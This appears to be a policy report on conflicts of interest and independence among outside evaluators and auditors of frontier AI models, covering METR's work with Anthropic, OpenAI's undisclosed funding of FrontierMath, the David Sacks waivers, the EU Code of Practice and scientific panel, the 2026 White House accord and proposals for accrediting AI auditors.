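| Early work on GPT-4 and Claude | Informal pilots and research collaborations | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| Review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact it, but did neither |
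| Assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026 | Deep access to internal information | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did so extensively |

METR stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard its early work as an audit of either model or as meaningful oversight. The correction mattered because an evaluator's name in a system card can reassure readers even if the evaluator saw little and could disclose even less.

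The second arrangement let METR say more, but Anthropic still had the final say. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said that Anthropic had removed nothing and that its comments had not changed any of their conclusions. They also called their review fairly lightweight and said they expected different terms in future.

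A veto can bias the published record even if the evaluators are impartial. Suppose their assessments have no bias on average and a standard deviation of 4 points, and the developer blocks the less favourable half. The published assessments would then average about 3.2 points too favourable, slightly more than the 3-point bias of the tied expert in the earlier example. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used its veto this way, but outsiders can't tell how often a developer has blocked a report unless the evaluator is free to say so.

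In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks in its offices, company equipment and use of its internal tools, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Financial auditors also normally work at their clients' premises, but a listed company needs its auditor's signature on its accounts, and the auditor can refuse to sign if the company withholds records. Anthropic, by contrast, can still release a model if METR leaves.

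METR published the results of this closer access in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

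That improves considerably on the early confidentiality agreements because readers know roughly what is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. A second evaluator might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but would have needed Anthropic's permission to see it.

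Some AI safety researchers think that depending on a developer for access is almost as serious a conflict as working there, because an outsider who values the access will want to keep it. This is more plausible for a lone researcher whose project needs a particular company's unreleased model. It seems too strong for an organisation with its own money, which could survive losing one developer's cooperation. Owning shares in the developer would add another conflict in either case.

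### FrontierMath

Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its hundreds of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Existing models solved less than 2 percent of them. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that developers couldn't train models on the answers.

On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 percent. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. In January 2025, someone posting on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, pointed out the note and complained that many contributors had not known who was paying for their work.

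Besiroglu, who was still at Epoch, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the project, and had not named the company. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

The funding gave OpenAI access to the test. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and had the solutions to all but 50. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Even if it kept that promise, it could study the problems to see where its models were weak, while its competitors could not. The undisclosed tie therefore affected comparisons between developers as well as the credibility of o3's score.

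Holding back 50 solutions makes it possible to look for cheating. If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, it may have learned from them. But with a true success rate of 25 percent on both sets, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75/50 + 0.25 × 0.75/250) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. Gaps of up to about 13 points could easily arise by chance. The check would catch a model that had memorised most of the answers, but could miss one with a modest advantage.

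When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10 percent, much lower than the one OpenAI had advertised in December. The gap doesn't show that the December score was dishonest, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But Epoch's decision to publish a much lower score than its funder had is some evidence that it was independent in fact, even though it had earlier failed to appear so.

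Epoch has since committed to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, which would cover both facts it left out in 2024. On its support page, Epoch also says it aims to charge partners at least as much as industry consultants would, so that it doesn't subsidise them, and spends any profit mainly on public research.

For the mathematicians who contributed problems to FrontierMath, the timing of disclosure matters as much as its content. Several said afterwards that they were not sure they would have contributed if they had known about OpenAI's access. In the experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, the prospect of disclosure improved advice because advisers could turn down the conflict of interest. The FrontierMath contributors found out only after they had handed over their problems. A public statement on publication day would have warned the benchmark's readers,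 but it would have come too late for the contributors to refuse.

### The waivers for David Sacks

Officials who set AI policy can also have conflicts. In 2025 David Sacks, co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while continuing to work at the firm. He was a special government employee, like most FDA advisers, and the same criminal statute applied to him.

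The White House counsel gave Sacks two waivers under that statute, one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI later in the year. According to the first, Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of digital-asset investments, at least $85 million of which was his. In both waivers, the counsel concluded that his remaining interests were not substantial enough to be likely to affect his work for the government. This is the (b)(1) test that the FDA used for the spine surgeon.

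Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Sacks was guiding the country's cryptocurrency policy while leading a firm that invested in the industry, which would normally be illegal. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. She said he had followed the rules, that the Office of Government Ethics had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, and that his government job had cost him money.

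The number of investments is a poor measure of the size of the conflict. Many software companies now describe themselves as AI companies, and tiny stakes in 449 companies may be worth less than a large stake in one. But AI policy can affect hundreds of companies at once, while an FDA committee usually considers a single drug. An adviser on AI policy can therefore gain a little from each of many holdings, none of which would look important alone.

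Ethics officials may also weigh a financial interest against the person's total wealth, as the FDA did for the surgeon. It makes sense to treat $50,000 as less tempting to a rich person than to a poor one. But for an official with $200 million, a holding worth 2 percent of their wealth would be $4 million, which would probably matter to almost anyone.

There is a reasonable case for having an experienced investor advise on AI, since he may know which companies are struggling and how a rule would affect them. Whether that knowledge was worth the conflict of interest depends partly on how much money he had at stake. Unlike the FDA's published waivers, Sacks's public ethics filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes in AI and cryptocurrency companies, according to the Times.

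## Rules on who may evaluate AI models

METR and Apollo Research follow conflict-of-interest rules they wrote themselves. Governments have started to set rules too, but so far these are looser than the rules for drug advisers and financial auditors. The European Union has defined what makes an outside evaluator independent and qualified. In the United States, six companies promised the White House in September 2026 that they would use independent auditors, but the agreement doesn't define independence.

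### The EU Code's test

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. A company can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, or in its own way. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

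Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, agree to test their models and to have outside evaluators test them too. The evaluators must cover each of the four systemic risks the chapter names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the final version kept outside evaluation despite talk of dropping it.

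To count as independent, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. Contractual safeguards and "suitable conflict of interest policies" must protect that freedom. To count as qualified, the evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and appropriate information security. It must also agree to keep any commercial secrets it needs to see.

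Dependence is narrower than conflict of interest. An ordinary fee presumably doesn't make an evaluator dependent on a developer, since otherwise no developer could pay an evaluator. But it is unclear how much of an evaluator's income could come from one developer before the evaluator counted as dependent. Someone who owns shares in the developer has a financial interest in it but doesn't necessarily depend on it. There is no cooling-off period, so a person could leave a developer's safety team and evaluate its next model a month later.

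The test also covers only ties to the developer whose model is under evaluation. A consultant to a rival developer passes, and on a literal reading a rival's employee does too, though few developers would accept one as an evaluator. The European Medicines Agency would exclude both from judging a drug if they worked on another drug for the same condition. An evaluator's own conflict-of-interest policy could close these gaps, but the Code doesn't specify what a suitable policy contains.

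The Code's standard for expertise is fairly generous. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. Evidence of expertise can include a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. In a new field, equivalent experience from study or related work is enough. A biosecurity researcher in her early thirties could qualify without having worked for an AI developer, whereas FDA committees usually look for people with long careers. This standard makes the pool of eligible evaluators a good deal larger.

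The developer has to give evaluators adequate access, time and computing power. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the questions in a secret benchmark. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define "appropriate" access.

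These rules could create a lot of work for a small field. If ten companies each release three new models a year, and an outside team spends 20 working days testing each model for each of the four risks, that makes 120 evaluations a year. They would take 2,400 team-days, enough to occupy about 11 teams full-time at 220 working days a year.

The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that within a few years hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations, above which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. On the same assumptions, 200 models a year would need about 73 teams. The Code reduces the burden by exempting models that are no more capable or dangerous than one the company has already assessed.

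### When a developer finds nobody

A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it searches for qualified ones and finds none. The Code requires "early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days, and the developer must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint a qualified one, it must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

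Interface, a think tank, had proposed a similar exemption for developers that searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It argued that this would account for the shortage of evaluators while giving new organisations enough certainty to enter the market.

Like an FDA waiver, the exception responds to a shortage of unconflicted experts. A waiver admits an expert with a conflict, whereas the exception lets the developer proceed with no outside expert. The developer's employees then do all the testing, and they have a bigger conflict than nearly any outsider.

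Suppose only five people outside the developer understand a particular biological risk, and all five earn much of their living by consulting for the developer. None of them meets the Code's test, but any of them would probably be more independent than the developer's own staff, so a waiver would serve the public better here. The argument for the Code's approach is that the developer can still hire one of the five but can't present the result as an independent evaluation.

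A bigger weakness is that the developer decides whether the search has failed. With an FDA waiver, the agency decides and must give its reasons. A developer that wanted to avoid outside scrutiny could offer a low fee or restrictive publication terms and attract no suitable applicants. The Code sets no minimum fee. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, can ask for records of the developer's key decisions, so it could at least examine how the developer had searched.

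It is unclear whether any developer has used the exception. Companies tell the AI Office how they assessed their models, but their published summaries only have to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, so the public might never hear of a failed search for evaluators. Because the standard for expertise is generous, a developer should find it easier to justify a failed search for experts on an obscure biological danger than for experts on cyberattacks, which thousands of security specialists understand.

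### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act also set up a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), panel members can also evaluate models for the Commission. The panel can formally alert the AI Office, by simple majority, that a model may pose a risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information from the developer, test the model and request safety measures.

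Members of the European Commission's panel of experts can be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Their declarations of interests are public, as they are at the European Medicines Agency.

This rule is stricter than the Code's test in one respect, because it excludes people with any current contract, even one they don't depend on. But the ban applies only during the renewable two-year term, so a specialist could end a consulting contract the day before she joined. The Commission could still turn her down, because the selection criteria separately require members to have no conflicts of interest with AI providers.

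Candidates needed up-to-date scientific or technical knowledge of AI or its effects. The call for applications asked for proven expertise in areas such as model evaluation, risk assessment, technical safeguards and misuse. On June 1, 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 experts. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes their experience as covering frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. The experts include Adam Gleave from Britain, Cassidy Nelson from Australia and Anna Katariina Wisakanto from Finland, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

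The Commission filled every seat, so a ban on current contracts doesn't seem to make a panel impossible to recruit, though it's unclear whether the best candidates applied. Nationality quotas also narrowed the choice. Each EU country and each neighbouring country in the EU's trade area gets one to three members, and together these countries must supply at least 80 percent of the panel. That leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else, including Americans, although most frontier developers are in the United States.

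One member's conflict of interest matters little when all 60 members of the panel vote, but it could matter much more on a narrow question. If a model seems able to help someone make a pathogen, only a handful of members may know enough biology to judge, and the rest will probably defer to them. The panel also pays individual members to act as rapporteurs on particular tasks, and a rapporteur's conflict could shape the advice before anyone votes.

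The experts who led the Code's drafting also wanted the EU to employ more specialists full-time. They recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly and paying far more than government jobs usually do. Full-time public employment normally ends a specialist's paid work for a developer, but she may still have friends there or hope to return.

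### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

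Each company promised to put internal controls on its models, have an internal team check that they work, bring in an outsider to assess them, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. For the outside assessment, each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

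The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but a control can operate as intended and still be weak. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with standards that the company didn't write. Under the accord, however, the signatories meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, so the companies under audit will have a large say in what counts as good enough.

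The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House announced that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). SpaceX now appears on the list of companies in place of xAI. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so an auditor may start work before there is a settled standard to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

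The White House statement did not name any auditors, and in early December it was still unclear whom the companies would hire. Anthropic might argue that it has already complied, because in September it chose Accenture to evaluate its models. The accord's wording does not obviously rule this out, even though the two companies have a joint business group.

Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, ran the SEC when it relaxed its auditor independence rules in 2020, so he knows how detailed such rules can be. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 are a precedent for leaving the detail out. Some of them called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller pointed out that these didn't specify who would audit the technology either.

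### The audit firms' objection

Companies that sell audits soon criticised the accord. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argued that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and that a firm might be hired to judge a developer's controls after helping to design them. US audit law bans a very similar arrangement.

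Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He argues that a credible market "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't". Gujarat's pollution auditors were undercut in this way when a factory could buy a report for $200.

Both firms sell the kind of work that clearer rules would require, which is a reason for caution about the remedies they favour. But the objection is correct, as the accord's wording shows. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Requiring accreditation would benefit a firm that already has it, while a small research group that understands models better might not be able to afford it.

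Desai acknowledges that firms like hers don't have all the necessary skills. She thinks audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how someone might attack them, and assurance firms, which know how to check a company's controls and records. She also warns that expensive assessments could shut out small developers.

### A proposal based on financial audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had set out a much fuller scheme in January. It calls for auditors with deep access to confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare their practices with outside standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

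They recommend three safeguards for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop a developer from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would go through a cooling-off period, which the EU Code doesn't require.

Standard terms that give every auditor the same right to see documents and publish its findings would stop a developer from picking the auditor with the weakest contract, but the developer could still pick the one with the most lenient judgement.

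Brundage and colleagues are less definite about payment. They think someone should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but none of their eight recommended next steps would change who pays the auditor. One step would have AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public research on the quality of the audits. This research could expose a lenient auditor, but only after it had completed some lenient audits.

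They accept that one organisation may not know enough about AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. A nonprofit that understands models could work with a security company and an accounting firm. Everyone in the consortium, including assistants, would then need to be checked for conflicts of interest. In the breast implant litigation, nobody checked a biostatistician who was working as an assistant.

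The scheme also includes accreditation, with tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit would need staff who could tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and it would have to recruit them from the same small field.

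Brundage and colleagues would grade audits on four levels according to how much confidence they justify. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them at the lower levels, but could rule out any significant deception by the company at the highest. The paper recommends the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two aren't yet feasible. Publishing the grades would partly address Desai's worry that customers will mistake a narrow assessment for approval of the whole system.

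Some of the paper's 48 contributors come from organizations that could gain business if developers had to buy audits, including Apollo Research, the certification company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Many others work at universities or policy institutes. According to the paper, contributing to it does not imply agreement with all of it.

A harder problem is that some of the proposal's aims conflict. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without any loss of quality. But former employees of developers are among the people best able to staff new audit organisations, and a cooling-off period would temporarily keep them from auditing. The proposal is more convincing as a long-term design than as a way to find six auditors by the end of the year.

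### Accreditation

Desai describes a narrower standard that the American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company already offer. It combines SOC 2, an established type of examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. She calls it promising but says that better methods alone can't guarantee a credible result, because the people applying them also have to be competent and independent.

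In Europe, interface wants the AI Office to accredit and supervise evaluators. This would solve a problem with the EU Code, which leaves each developer to work out whether an evaluator qualifies. A public list of accredited evaluators would also make it harder for a developer to pretend it couldn't find a qualified one, since the AI Office could ask why the developer hadn't hired anyone on the list.

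Accreditation works best when people agree on what competent work looks like. Accountants can be judged against exams and decades of case law, but AI evaluators have to revise their methods whenever models become more capable. An accreditation body that checks for last year's methods could approve outdated evaluators and keep out better ones. Brundage and colleagues want the accrediting body to be able to change its standards as fast as the private sector does, partly because they worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise".

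### Three rules for a pool of 40

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose 40 specialists are qualified to evaluate a model for some risk. Developers employ 12 of them. Another 16 have consulted for at least one developer in the past year, including six for the developer whose model is under evaluation. The remaining 12 have no ties to developers. Half of each group accepts when asked.

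A regulator that excludes everyone with a tie is left with six evaluators. If it excludes only employees and the tested developer's own consultants, it has 11. If it waives all consultants' ties and excludes only employees, it has 14.

We can compare these panels using the squared-error sum. Suppose each specialist's random error has a standard deviation of 4 points. Suppose also that consultants to the tested developer favour it by 3 points, and that consultants to other developers favour it by 1 point out of general sympathy for the industry. A panel's bias is the average of its members' biases.

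| Rule | Panel | Paid by other developers only | Paid by the tested developer | Error if independent | Error if correlated at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude everyone with a tie | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| Exclude employees and the tested developer's consultants | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| Exclude employees only | 14 | 5 | 3 | 2.1 | 9.6 |

Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one adds five people. Almost half the panel has then recently taken money from the industry, and some may hope to work for the tested developer next, but that developer has paid none of them in the past year. Waiving the other consultants' ties adds only three more people, all of whom the tested developer has paid, and leaves more than half the panel with a tie to some developer. In the table, this last step makes the panel less accurate.

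The result depends on how biased the rivals' consultants are. If they lean more than about 2.4 points towards the tested developer, or 1.7 points when errors are correlated, the strictest rule does best. If they lean 1 point against the developer, their bias offsets that of its own consultants, and the panel of 14 does best. A regulator wouldn't know which of these was true, but it would know that the second relaxation adds fewer people than the first, and that the ties of those people are harder to defend in public.

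The regulator also needs evaluators with particular skills, which a headcount doesn't measure. If the only virologist who agrees to take part is a consultant to the developer being tested, excluding her could damage the evaluation far more than the table suggests.

None of the actual rules matches any of these three exactly. The EU Code's test would admit all the rivals' consultants and any of the tested developer's consultants who don't depend on its fees. The scientific panel's rule on contracts would exclude current consultants but not former ones. The White House accord leaves the choice to the developer.

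A cooling-off period would shrink every panel. If four of the 12 specialists with no current ties had left a developer within the past two years, a two-year rule would cut the strictest panel from six people to four.
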